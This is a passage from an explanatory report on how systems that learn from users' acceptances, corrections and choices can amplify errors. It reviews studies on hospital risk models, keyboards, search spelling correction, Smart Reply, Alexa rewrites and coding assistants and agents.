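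However, people do not always give in to suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students classify tweets about pandemic measures. Seven students worked alone, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that, in the second round, retrained on each student's own labels. This comes close to a direct human test of the feedback loop. The third group accepted 68% of suggestions in the first round and 69% in the second, so they did not become less critical as the model adapted to them. Their accuracy on check questions was 84% in the first round and 82% in the second.

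The check questions were a weak test of whether students could reject wrong suggestions, because the suggested labels were right at least 94% of the time. The retraining also covered at most 70 tweets per student. The researchers found no general amplification of bias but large differences between individuals, and they advise caution when using retrained suggestions with non-experts.

### When an error replaces the correct label

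When doctors act on a wrong prediction, they can cause the outcome it predicted. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) considers software that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly flags a patient as dying, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The hospital then records a death, and the false alarm enters the next training set as a correct prediction. This is label contamination, in which a model's output changes the labels that its next version learns from.

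The paper expresses this as a rule. Let y be the true label, with 1 for a patient who would die anyway and 0 for one who would survive with proper treatment. Let ŷ be the label in the hospital's records. Then:

- if y = 1, ŷ = 1;
- if y = 0 and the model predicts death, ŷ = 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise;
- if y = 0 and the model predicts survival, ŷ = 0.

The propagation probability, p, is the chance that a false alarm becomes a recorded death. In the spelling example, it corresponds to the 50% chance that someone who would have spelled the word correctly accepts the misspelling. Under the rule, only false alarms can change labels. The researchers chose this simplification because a missed warning does not turn a death into a survival.

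The false-positive rate is the share of patients with y = 0 whom the model wrongly flags. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and p = 1, a false-positive rate of 0.19 adds 171 recorded deaths among the other 900, for a total of 271. A rate of 0.09 adds 81, for a total of 181.

Adam and colleagues simulated the effect with MIMIC-IV, a set of real patient records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998, then retrained them each year until 2019 and tested them on the following year's patients. The researchers used the rule to change the labels themselves, and no doctor acted on the predictions.

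The models gave each patient a risk score and predicted death if the score passed a threshold. When the researchers chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines the share of deaths predicted with the share of death predictions that were correct, the false-positive rate was 0.19. Accepting a slightly lower F1 score at the start reduced it to 0.09. The threshold with the best initial F1 score did more damage over repeated updates. From about 2002 onwards, both a small neural network and a larger one were better on average at ranking patients by risk when they used the threshold with the lower false-positive rate. For the larger network, that threshold eventually gave a better F1 score too.

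A hospital could easily miss this decline. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with a false-positive rate of 0.19, also flags 70 of the 100 patients who would die anyway. It raises 241 alarms, of which only 70, or 29%, are right. If every false alarm leads to a death, all 241 alarms look right in the records. The model also appears to have caught 241 of 271 deaths, or 89%, when it actually caught 70%. Performance on contaminated labels can therefore look stable, or even improve, while true performance falls. A trial that hides the predictions from doctors would not reveal the problem, because hidden predictions cannot change anyone's treatment. To find it, the hospital needs labels that the model has not influenced, such as a verified sample.

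The main simulations used a worst case, setting p to 1 as if the software made every decision alone. The earlier *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), found that the false-positive rate grew uncontrollably with repeated updates if clinicians adopted every prediction.

The 2022 paper also tested lower values of p. One model had a false-positive rate of 0.2 and p = 0.5, so half of its false alarms changed a label. Another had a rate of 0.1 and p = 1. Both contaminated about the same number of labels at the first update, but the model with p = 0.5 deteriorated much less. According to the paper, this is because p = 0.5 corrects errors at random, including some that the model makes with high confidence, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones.

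Human checking may slow the feedback loop between suggestions and training data by more than you would expect from the number of corrections. But users of a writing assistant do not catch errors at random, so they could miss a popular error such as "sacreligious" almost every time, even if they miss few errors on average.

The choice of model and the update schedule also affected how fast performance declined. At a false-positive rate of 0.2, the largest network deteriorated much more than a simple logistic regression because it had enough capacity to learn the false labels, although it was the better model when the labels were clean. Updating more often made little difference when each update used all the data collected so far, but it did more harm when each update used only recent data. Cursor's frequent training on fresh responses is closer to using only recent data, though Cursor adjusts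 an existing model instead of training a new one each time.

Contaminated labels were also hard to find afterwards. On a dataset of credit decisions, none of the three detection methods the researchers tried did better than chance. For the hospital data, the most effective remedy was to exclude from later training every patient the model had flagged. The equivalent for a writing assistant would be to train only on text users wrote without accepting a suggestion, which would mean giving up the acceptance signal.

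### Retraining after use in a hospital

Hospital clinicians do not follow every alert. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and their agreement was associated with what they did next.

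This study examined contamination in the opposite direction. When a CHARTwatch alert is right and prompts effective treatment, the patient doesn't deteriorate, so the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A new version trained on such records learns to rate similar patients as low-risk, so successful alerts could make CHARTwatch less accurate.

The researchers simulated retraining on the assumption that alerts prevented deterioration in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, with 10% closest to what they had observed on the wards. They concluded that contamination would reduce CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but that the losses would add up. (AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient who deteriorates higher than one who does not.) Leaving out patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may help. The survey and chart review are field data, but the estimates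 of decline come from simulations. These findings suggest that the worst-case results overstate how fast the loop runs where people use their own judgement, but the study did not measure how often a false alert creates a false label.

Repeated retraining of this kind may not settle on a good model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2020) shows mathematically that successive risk scores can end up predicting their own effects or swing between two values. For example, one version gives a group of patients a high score, so doctors treat them and they stay well. The next version is trained on those good outcomes and gives the group a low score, so doctors do less and more of the patients become ill. The version after that gives the group a high score again. The paper also shows that performance can get worse even as methods for fitting the model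 improve.

### How new human data limits the loop

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how far a model can drift if people keep adding their own data. Their example is a website where some users tag their photos by hand and others let a model do it. In each round, people add m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far.

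How suggestions affect the next dataset depends on whether the model samples its answers or always gives its top choice. Suppose a dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors, and some photos contain nothing to tell the two apart. A model that always gives its top choice labels everyone in those photos a nurse and makes the next dataset more lopsided, while sampling keeps the original balance.

Sampling would also keep the share of misspellings stable in the spelling example. The assistant would show the misspelling to 60 people out of 100 and the correct spelling to 40. If half of each group accepted the suggestion and the others wrote what they would have written anyway, the documents would still contain 60 misspellings on average. This holds only if users accept both spellings equally often.

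The paper uses a calibration error, δ, to measure how far a model departs from its training data. If 60% of the training examples contain a misspelling and the model produces it 62% of the time, δ is 2 percentage points. Small errors can build up over successive rounds, because each new model learns from the previous model's output and may add its own error.

To see the limit, let G be the long-run gap between the model's output and the original human data. The model labels a share k/(m + k) of the new data, so the training data differ from the human data by that share of G. Training then adds at most δ:

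G ≤ [k/(m + k)]G + δ.

Solving for G gives

G ≤ [(m + k)/m]δ.

If people and the model label equal numbers of examples, the limit is 2δ. If the model labels nine examples for every one that people label, the limit is 10δ. With a δ of 2 percentage points, a misspelling that starts at 60% could rise to at most 64% in the first case and 80% in the second. With no new human data, m is zero and the formula sets no limit.

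The proof assumes that calibration error does not grow with the dataset, that people's requests stay the same, and that new human data follow the original pattern. Anchoring breaks the last assumption, because someone who types a sentence by hand after reading a suggestion may have been influenced by it. A developer who counted all hand-typed text towards m would therefore overestimate the protection.

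Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in simulations in which models labelled the data automatically, with no users choosing what to accept.

| Task | What they measured | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling activities in photos | Share labelled female where the true share is about 70% | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| Completing text by sampling | Average number of quotation marks | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
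| Completing text by searching for a likely output | Average number of quotation marks | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In all three runs, the model labelled 80% of the new data. Even when half of the data came from people, the female share in the first task reached 95%. Beam search exceeded the predicted limit for quotation marks, probably because its calibration error did not meet the theorem's conditions.

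A developer could easily overlook the drift. In a simpler task, classifying images of animals and vehicles, half of the images were dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new data, it predicted "dog" 0.8 percentage points more often, but its overall accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because it had more data.

### Repeated selection and changing tastes

Taori and Hashimoto left out the effect of users keeping some outputs and discarding others. Ferbach and colleagues show how this effect accumulates. If users choose from a very large number of options, t rounds of training on their choices have the same effect as one round of reward training with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with β = 0.1, which optimizes the reward much more strongly than a single round of user selection does.

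Keeping original data in the training mix can also provably hold the model within a fixed distance of where it started. With K options per choice, the proof requires that user-selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. For a system that shows four images, as Midjourney does, that is less than 25%. This condition is sufficient but not a sharp limit, so the model might also stay within a fixed distance at a higher share.

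These results assume that users' tastes are fixed. Wei and colleagues instead assume that users' preferences move slightly towards the model's average output after each round. If the developer trains only on selected outputs, the system can settle into many different outcomes, depending on where it starts. In one simulation, users began with a preference for pictures of airplanes, and airplanes rose from about 10% of the model's output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, the model moved towards cats instead.

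Strong selection was enough to drive the collapse, so the changing preferences were probably not the main cause. They moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and faster or slower changes gave much the same result. But changing preferences could make the collapse harder to notice in a real product, because users who have grown used to an error would rate it more highly.

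Enough real data prevented the collapse. When real images made up 90% of each training batch, all ten categories stayed close to their original shares from either starting point. When they made up half, four categories that the researchers wanted to protect fell below the target of 8% each. About a third was enough to meet the target when the researchers chose more of the real data from categories that needed protection. For a writing assistant, this suggests adding checked examples of words that people tend to misspell, instead of relying on more text in general.

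Real data may also be a weak defence when some users choose badly on purpose. In the simulations reported in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from malicious users' choices.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of a feedback loop between chat models and the public. They began with a mathematical model in which many people and one AI estimate the same quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and consults the AI, and the AI learns from everyone's stated beliefs. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

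Let N be the total number of members in the group, counting both the people and the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, and becomes confident in a false answer if it is above 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. Large groups do not automatically cross this threshold, because people tend to give each individual opinion less weight as a group grows.

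In one simulation, a small language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI adviser that could see the whole group's opinions. On all four topics tested, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. The simulated people received no new evidence from the world that could have pulled their opinions back.

The researchers used field data from WildChat to measure the variety of ideas in what users wrote, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a GPT model. They would expect this pattern if each version had learned from what people were already saying and then reinforced it.

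Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety on these topics fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users and controlled for other differences, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, and a loss of variety does not necessarily mean more errors, since people can converge on something true.

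A stronger test would assign users at random to different versions of a model and follow what they write over time. Qiu and colleagues argue that AI companies are best placed to run such a test, since they control the models and hold the logs. Outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

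## Common errors in spelling, keyboards and voice assistants

Search engines, phone keyboards and voice assistants learned from users' words years before chat models did. Their developers have published detailed accounts of how common mistakes get into them and what keeps some of those mistakes out.

### Correcting searches with other people's searches

In *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge of web users*, Cucerzan and Brill (2004) built a spelling corrector for web searches from logs of past queries. About 10 to 15% of queries contained errors. Dictionaries could not keep up with the new names people searched for, such as "shrek" and "nsync", but query logs contain such names as soon as people search for them.

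The two Microsoft researchers couldn't simply treat every frequent query as valid, because the misspelling "britny spears" was much more common than the correct query "bayesian nets". Instead, their system compared each query with others that looked like it. Given a query s, it searched nearby spellings for the string t with the highest value of

P(t | s), which is proportional to P(t) × P(s | t).

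P(t) depends on how often people search for t. P(s | t) is the chance that someone who meant t would type s, and it is higher when the two look alike. In one log, "albert einstein" appeared 4,834 times and its most common misspelling, "albert einstien", 525 times. Given the misspelling, a spelling corrector chooses the correct form if its ninefold lead in frequency outweighs the lower P(s | t) that results from swapping two letters.

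The system then repeated the search from its own answer. It turned "anol scwartegger" into "arnold schwartnegger", then "arnold schwarznegger", and finally "arnold schwarzenegger". The original misspelling was too far from the correct name to fix in one step, but other people's milder misspellings lay in between. The search stopped when no nearby string scored higher than the current one.

To see which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured how often the system agreed with human annotators. They used one test set of random queries and another from people who had typed two similar queries in a row, such as "audio flie" and then "audio file".

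| Version of the system | Valid queries | Misspelled queries | Retyped queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.8% | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| No trusted dictionary | 72.2% | 61.1% | 59.2% |
| No query log | 82.1% | 52.8% | 44.9% |
| One step only | 88.0% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The log was more useful than the dictionary for correcting misspelled queries, but the dictionary was more useful for keeping the system from changing valid queries. Extending the log from two months to four raised agreement on misspelled queries from 67.2% to 69.4%. The system also changed more valid queries, however, so overall agreement fell from 81.8% to 81.2%.

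The method assumes that correct spellings are more frequent than misspellings, which Cucerzan and Brill describe only as a tendency. Suppose that 60% of people who search for "sacrilegious" type "sacreligious". A system that relied on the log alone would not correct them. It would also change a rarer misspelling, "sacreligous", to the popular one, which is one letter away, while the correct word is three letters away. Correction would stop there, because the correct spelling is less common than the popular error. A dictionary gives some protection for ordinary words like this one, but not for most names.

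Relying on frequency can also lead a system to replace what the person wanted with something more common. The system changed the correct query "2002 kawasaki ninja zx6e" to "zx6r", a more popular motorcycle, and changed "gogle" to "google" when the annotators thought the person wanted "goggle". Cucerzan and Brill considered many such suggestions reasonable and thought a bad one might do the user little harm. That is fair for a suggestion above search results, which people can ignore, but less so for a keyboard that replaces the word as they type.

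### How keyboards learn from typing

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, can't suggest a word that is missing from its vocabulary and may "correct" that word even when the user typed it properly. Google therefore looks for new words in what people type. To avoid collecting the text, it uses federated learning, which it has developed for Gboard since 2017, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

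A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model on its stored text, usually while charging and idle, and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, counting phones with more text more heavily, and sends out the new model for another round. Training for next-word prediction treats whatever the user typed next as the right answer, so without some other safeguard, a misspelling that many people type becomes a likely prediction.

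In *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, Chen, Mathews and colleagues (2019) used federated learning to train a model that spelled out words missing from the vocabulary. The words it learned from American phones included "gunna", "sumthin" and "tommorow". They grouped these as slang and deliberate misspellings, though "tommorow" looks like an ordinary mistake. They also ran the method on Reddit comments, where they could compare its output with the original text. There "alot" was the fourth most common unknown word, making up 0.26% of unknown words in the comments and 0.29% in the model's output. They left filtering out unintended typos to future work and suggested that people maintain lists of wanted and unwanted words.

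Later that year, several of the same researchers described such a safeguard in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (Chen, Suresh and colleagues, 2019). Gboard's prediction models typically used a vocabulary that people had carefully checked to remove misspellings and wrong capitals. A model that chooses only from this list can't suggest "tommorow", however many people type it. But it can still suggest "your" where "you're" belongs, because both are on the list.

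Because people often type "new york" without capitals, the same team trained the model that predicts the next word on lower-case text from users' typing, and took the capitals from a second model built on text from other sources. Suppose that the first model gives "york" an 80% probability after "new", and the second gives a 99% probability that the word is capitalized there. The keyboard then gives "York" a probability of about 79% and "york" about 1%.

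Google has since added strong privacy protections, but these don't remove popular errors. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that learned from user data used federated learning with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, usually by adding random noise. This hides strings that only a few people type, such as a password or a personal misspelling, but a model can still learn a misspelling that millions share, just as it can learn a new word, because so many people type it.

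Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe this kind of filter in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*. Groups of phones voted on unknown words one character at a time. If "COV" was already a common beginning, a phone whose owner had typed "COVID-19" could vote only for "COVI", and it added noise to its vote. With 15 million American users, the words the method found made up 16.8% of the unknown words typed by a test group. They included the new word "dragonborn", but also "srry", "Soooooo" and "georgetown" without its capital. The team did not report how many of the words were mistakes.

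Google has also used a dictionary, a source that doesn't depend on word frequency. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) lists typos among the causes of unknown words and describes work with the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy, on a more refined Spanish dictionary. After Google retrained its models with this dictionary, the share of unknown words fell by 7.3%, and users went back to change typed words less often.

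### Proofreading with known answers

Google trains its proofreading feature, which corrects a sentence or paragraph with one tap, on mistakes it creates itself. *Proofread* (2024) describes an early version trained on simulated typing errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*. They had a large Gemini model add grammatical errors to mostly clean sentences and then correct them. They discarded the examples in which the correction did not match the original sentence, about 40% of the total. A program then added typing slips, such as missing or swapped letters.

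The model learns to recover the original sentence, so a misspelling doesn't become the right answer just because many users type it. But an error already present in a supposedly clean sentence would still become a training target.

Acceptance signals affect only the choice of training examples. The researchers weighted sentences using click-through and accept rates from live tests of ten earlier models, along with a small model, trained on users' typing through federated learning, that helped measure how closely each sentence resembled real phone text. They set the weights so that scores on the test data would better predict the live results, then trained on roughly the half of the synthetic examples with the highest weights. Users' behaviour did not determine the corrected versions in those examples.

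In a live comparison, people used the new model's corrections more, with measures such as click-through and accept rate improving by 2.47% to 7.18%. To assess quality, the team used another Gemini model as a judge. The share of corrections it found acceptable rose from 68.7% to 70.5% on the older test data and from 71.4% to 85.8% on the new synthetic data.

### Popular replies that don't fit

A common phrase can be correct English but a poor suggestion. Google's Smart Reply, launched in 2015, offered three short answers to an email. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. The team had trained it to produce likely replies, and "I love you" was common enough to be a safe guess when no other reply was clearly more likely. Because the prototype showed its top choices instead of sampling,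 a reply that ranked only slightly above the others would appear every time.

The team solved this by adjusting each reply's probability for how common the reply was in general. For example, suppose that after a question about meeting times, "I love you" has a probability of 2% and "Tuesday works for me" has 1%. If "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies and "Tuesday works for me" only 0.05%, the question has made the first no more likely than usual but the second 20 times as likely, so "Tuesday works for me" ranks higher.

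In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) found that frequent replies could be badly written or rude, such as "your the best!" and "Leave me alone". Blocking individual words would not catch either, so they restricted the system to a fixed set of replies. Software grouped the most frequent sentences by meaning, and human raters checked whether replies belonged in their groups, such as ways of saying thanks. A misspelled thank-you could therefore, in principle, have passed.

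The highest-scoring replies also tended to be similar. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", most were versions of "Yes, I'll be there". Refusals scored poorly, perhaps because people prefer to word them less directly. The team removed replies with the same meaning and, when the leading suggestions were all positive, replaced the third with a refusal. When they switched off the system's rules for variety, clicks fell by about 7.5%.

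Acceptance therefore rose when the system showed some less probable replies, presumably because a person who can't attend has no use for three replies that all say yes. Google added in its product announcement of the same title that the replies people chose or ignored would help improve later suggestions. Without the rule about refusals, those records would have contained few cases in which people could choose a refusal.

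### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

When Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, misunderstands a request, people often rephrase it. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that used these second attempts to correct the first ones. If many people said "play imagine dragons" after Alexa had heard "play maj and dragons", the system learned to replace the misheard request with the correct one before acting on it.

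The researchers took three months of logs from millions of customers and split them into sessions in which no two consecutive requests were more than 45 seconds apart. They treated the sessions as paths through a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current one. A path ended in failure if the customer told Alexa to stop, or gave up after Alexa could not handle the request. Every other ending counted as a success.

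To decide whether to replace request s with request t, the system computed

score(t) = P(success | t) × [P₀(t | s) + P₁(t | s) + P₂(t | s) + …],

where Pₙ(t | s) is the chance of going from s to t in exactly n steps. Suppose that "play maj and dragons" succeeds 10% of the time as it stands, and that 40% of customers follow it with "play imagine dragons", which succeeds 90% of the time. The score is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. This is higher than 10%, so the system makes the replacement.

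In live tests, the rewrites reduced failed requests by more than 30%. They significantly improved customers' experience 11.8 times as often as they made it significantly worse. This is good evidence that learning from users can correct far more errors than it introduces.

The system also learned some bad rewrites from the log. For example, it changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". The researchers explain that if a request usually fails for a time, customers may ask for something similar instead. The Markov chain then treats the substitute as a better way of saying the original. The system also changed some requests to generic ones, such as "shuffle my songs", because customers had tried several ways to get what they wanted and then settled for anything that worked.

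Amazon blocked rewrites that led to significantly more failures than the original request. However, if a customer hears the wrong album and says nothing, the request counts as a success, so this check can miss wrong rewrites that people tolerate.

### When Alexa's rewrites entered its own data

Once Alexa began rewriting requests, its logs included people's responses to the rewritten requests as well as to requests in their original wording. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) found that the two simple ways of reading these logs both caused errors.

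If the system ignored its own rewrites, a misheard request such as "play theme" began to look successful, because Alexa had changed it to "play team by lorde". The system then dropped the rewrite, customers had to rephrase again, and the system relearned the same correction. If it treated every rewrite as the customer's next attempt, a bad rewrite made a correct request look faulty. For example, when Alexa changed "play la da dee" to "play lady", the failures counted against "play la da dee", and the system was slow to recover.

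The new version compared how often a request succeeded with and without the rewrite. It used these counts to estimate the probability that rewriting was better. If 30 of 100 requests succeed unchanged and 60 of 100 succeed after rewriting, that probability is above 99.9%. If only 33 of 100 succeed after rewriting, it is about 68%. The system gave more weight to rewrites that seemed to help, and less to those that customers followed with a similar-sounding request, which suggested that Alexa had misunderstood them.

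When the researchers repeatedly retrained both versions on new feedback, the older version became less accurate and the newer one improved. In tests of nearly six weeks covering six languages, the newer version reduced failures by a further 23% to 31% compared with the older one. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a system finds good rewrites while avoiding bad ones, was also 27.45% higher.

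The repair still depended on an automatic model to decide whether customers were satisfied. It had too little data on rare requests, so it tended to follow the larger group of customers. A popular rewrite that suddenly became wrong could also persist. If the log holds 900,000 successes and 100,000 failures for a rewrite, the rewrite's success rate falls to 50% only after another 800,000 failures. Amazon used separate checks that it updated more often to catch such cases sooner.

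### Can common usage be wrong?

Usage largely determines what is standard in a language, so it may seem odd to call a spelling wrong when most people use it. Cucerzan and Brill appealed to this idea by quoting Wittgenstein's remark that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language".

The objection is largely right for slang, new words and informal spellings. Someone who types "srry" or "Soooooo" usually means to, and a keyboard that changes it to the dictionary form gets in the way. Standard spelling can also change. If enough careful writers adopt "sacreligious", dictionaries may eventually list it, and it will no longer be an error.

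How often people type a spelling doesn't show whether they would keep it on reflection. Many people who type "tommorow" would change it if someone pointed it out, and until the standard changes, readers may take it for a mistake. A user who types "audio flie" and then "audio file" shows that the first was a slip. Such corrections are better evidence of what users consider right than counts of how often each spelling is typed. Accepted suggestions are weaker evidence than corrections, because a keyboard that offers a spelling also makes it more common.

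The correct form of a name depends much less on usage, and most facts don't depend on it at all. The 525 searches for "albert einstien" don't change how Einstein spelled his name, and one motorcycle model doesn't become another because the other is more popular. A function that gives February 28 days in leap years would still return wrong dates even if every programmer accepted it.

Meaning is harder, because usage settles what a word means in general but not what a particular person meant by it or whether it fits the case at hand. The clinicians who chose "ultrasonography" when "echocardiogram" was missing from their list used a real word with its ordinary meaning, but the record no longer showed that the scan was of the heart. Similarly, "carter four" is a valid request that many people make. Amazon could use a music catalogue to check whether an album exists, but only the customer knows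 which one they wanted, and Amazon can't learn this from their silence after they hear the wrong one.

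## Code completion and coding agents

Acceptance should be better evidence of correctness for code than for spelling or music. A programmer who accepts wrong code often finds out within minutes, when the program crashes or prints nonsense, while a customer who hears the wrong album may never tell Alexa. Researchers can also check how good this evidence is by following accepted code through the editor and into the project's later history.

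### Acceptance and programmers' performance

In 2022, Albert Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub compared Copilot users' logs with their survey answers. Acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive people felt than measures of how long the accepted code lasted.

Programmers may feel productive without finishing working code sooner. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve short coding problems. Some worked without help, and the others had autocomplete or chat from one of several models. A problem counted as solved only when the code passed hidden tests. People without help took about 400 seconds per problem.

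| Model | Time per problem, compared with no help | Autocomplete suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% |

CodeLlama-34b seemed to save people about a minute per problem, in times that combine autocomplete and chat, yet people accepted its suggestions least often. Acceptance matched how helpful people later said a model had been, but not how fast they had worked with it. This evidence is only suggestive, because only GPT-3.5's time saving was unlikely to be due to chance, and the gap between acceptance rates of 5% and 9% could be due to chance. Participants were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared automatically.

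Retention was a better signal than acceptance in this experiment. Accepted code from the two faster models was more likely than accepted code from CodeLlama-7b to still be in place after 15, 30 and 60 seconds.

### Accepted code that programmers delete

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, used the same logs to measure how much accepted code remained at the end of each task. They took accepted suggestions of at least 40 characters and searched for fragments of them in the last saved version of the code. Programmers had kept only 13.7% of the suggestions intact and discarded 62.2%. They had discarded 81.1% of the code copied from chat and kept none of it intact.

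The result was very different in another set of logs, where people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, and 92.8% of the model's characters stayed in the final text. One possible reason is that programmers have to return to their code when they run it, while writers don't have to reread their sentences. Davalos and Zhang caution that the two groups also differed in their tasks and in the length of the suggestions they saw.

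Programmers working on their own projects discard less. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi et al., 2026) traced 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, using a VS Code extension that saved the file whenever the developer paused. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. They mostly either deleted a completion or left it whole, and in 36% of cases their own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. When they edited, they most often changed what the code did (56% of the saved edits), and far less often its style or names. Some of those changes must have fixed bugs and others added features, but the files came without tests, so the researchers could not tell how many did each.

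Even a short retention check would exclude most abandoned completions, since editing drops off steeply after the first 15 minutes. But if users mostly keep completions unchanged or delete them entirely, the code that remains has often never been corrected.

### Retained code that later needs repair

Coding agents write and change whole files on request, so their users have much more code to check. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved change to the project. The share was 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together, and 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of what the user committed.

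Vibe coding looks better when judged by how much of the code users keep. Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known types of security weakness, before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint work and 0.12 for code people wrote themselves. The researchers point out that users may keep more vibe-coded lines because the code suits them better or because they check it less. The warnings make the second explanation more plausible, though Semgrep can raise false alarms and the developers chose which tasks to hand over.

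Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code for longer. They tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, noted whether a later commit changed or removed it, and classified that commit's purpose. By the end, 75.8% of agents' lines were untouched, compared with 65.6% of people's. But the agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time to change them, and comparisons within the same project showed no clear difference in survival. Bug-fixing commits, however, changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's (95% confidence interval 6% to 116%).

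| Code | Share kept | Sign of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work (Baumann and colleagues) | 55.9% of agents' code committed | 0.15 warnings per 1,000 committed lines |
| Vibe coding (Baumann and colleagues) | 65.0% of agents' code committed | 0.47 warnings per 1,000 committed lines |
| People's lines (Xia and Miller) | 65.6% untouched | 2.7% changed by a bug fix within 180 days |
| Agents' lines (Xia and Miller) | 75.8% untouched | 4.0% changed by a bug fix within 180 days |

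In both comparisons, the code that people kept more of also had more signs of defects. The last two rows help explain how this can happen. Bug fixes changed 4.0% of agents' lines within six months, while about a quarter of the lines had changed for any reason by the end of the study. Retention figures therefore change mostly because of new features, tidying and changes of plan, and a rise in bugs large enough to matter to users could easily go unnoticed.

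*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) applied the designs of five earlier studies to one set of 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Using Xia and Miller's design, it too found no significant difference in overall survival within projects, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how bug-fix commits were identified. Rules based on keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with those labels about as well as two people did with each other.

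Retention was just as sensitive to the method of calculation for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. The team ran 22 versions of the comparison between projects. When the calculation treated every line as independent, Devin's code seemed to need changes sooner than people's in 15 of them. That number fell to 3 when the calculation allowed for one commit often changing many lines in the same project. Including files copied from other projects also distorted the results, because an update replaces such files all at once. It raised the share of people's lines that later changed, from 30.1% to 50.3%. A company that trains on retention has to make the same choices, and a poor choice could lead it to reward its model for an artifact of the calculation.

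### Code that passes review

On shared projects, a contributor usually proposes a change as a pull request, and someone else decides whether to merge it into the main code. A merge looks like a more careful form of acceptance, but the evidence is mixed.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days. Another pull request that looked like a fix followed 22.9% of them, but the researchers could verify a fix for only 4.5%. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's in the same projects. Most merged changes had no verified fix in that time, which counts in favour of merging as a signal.

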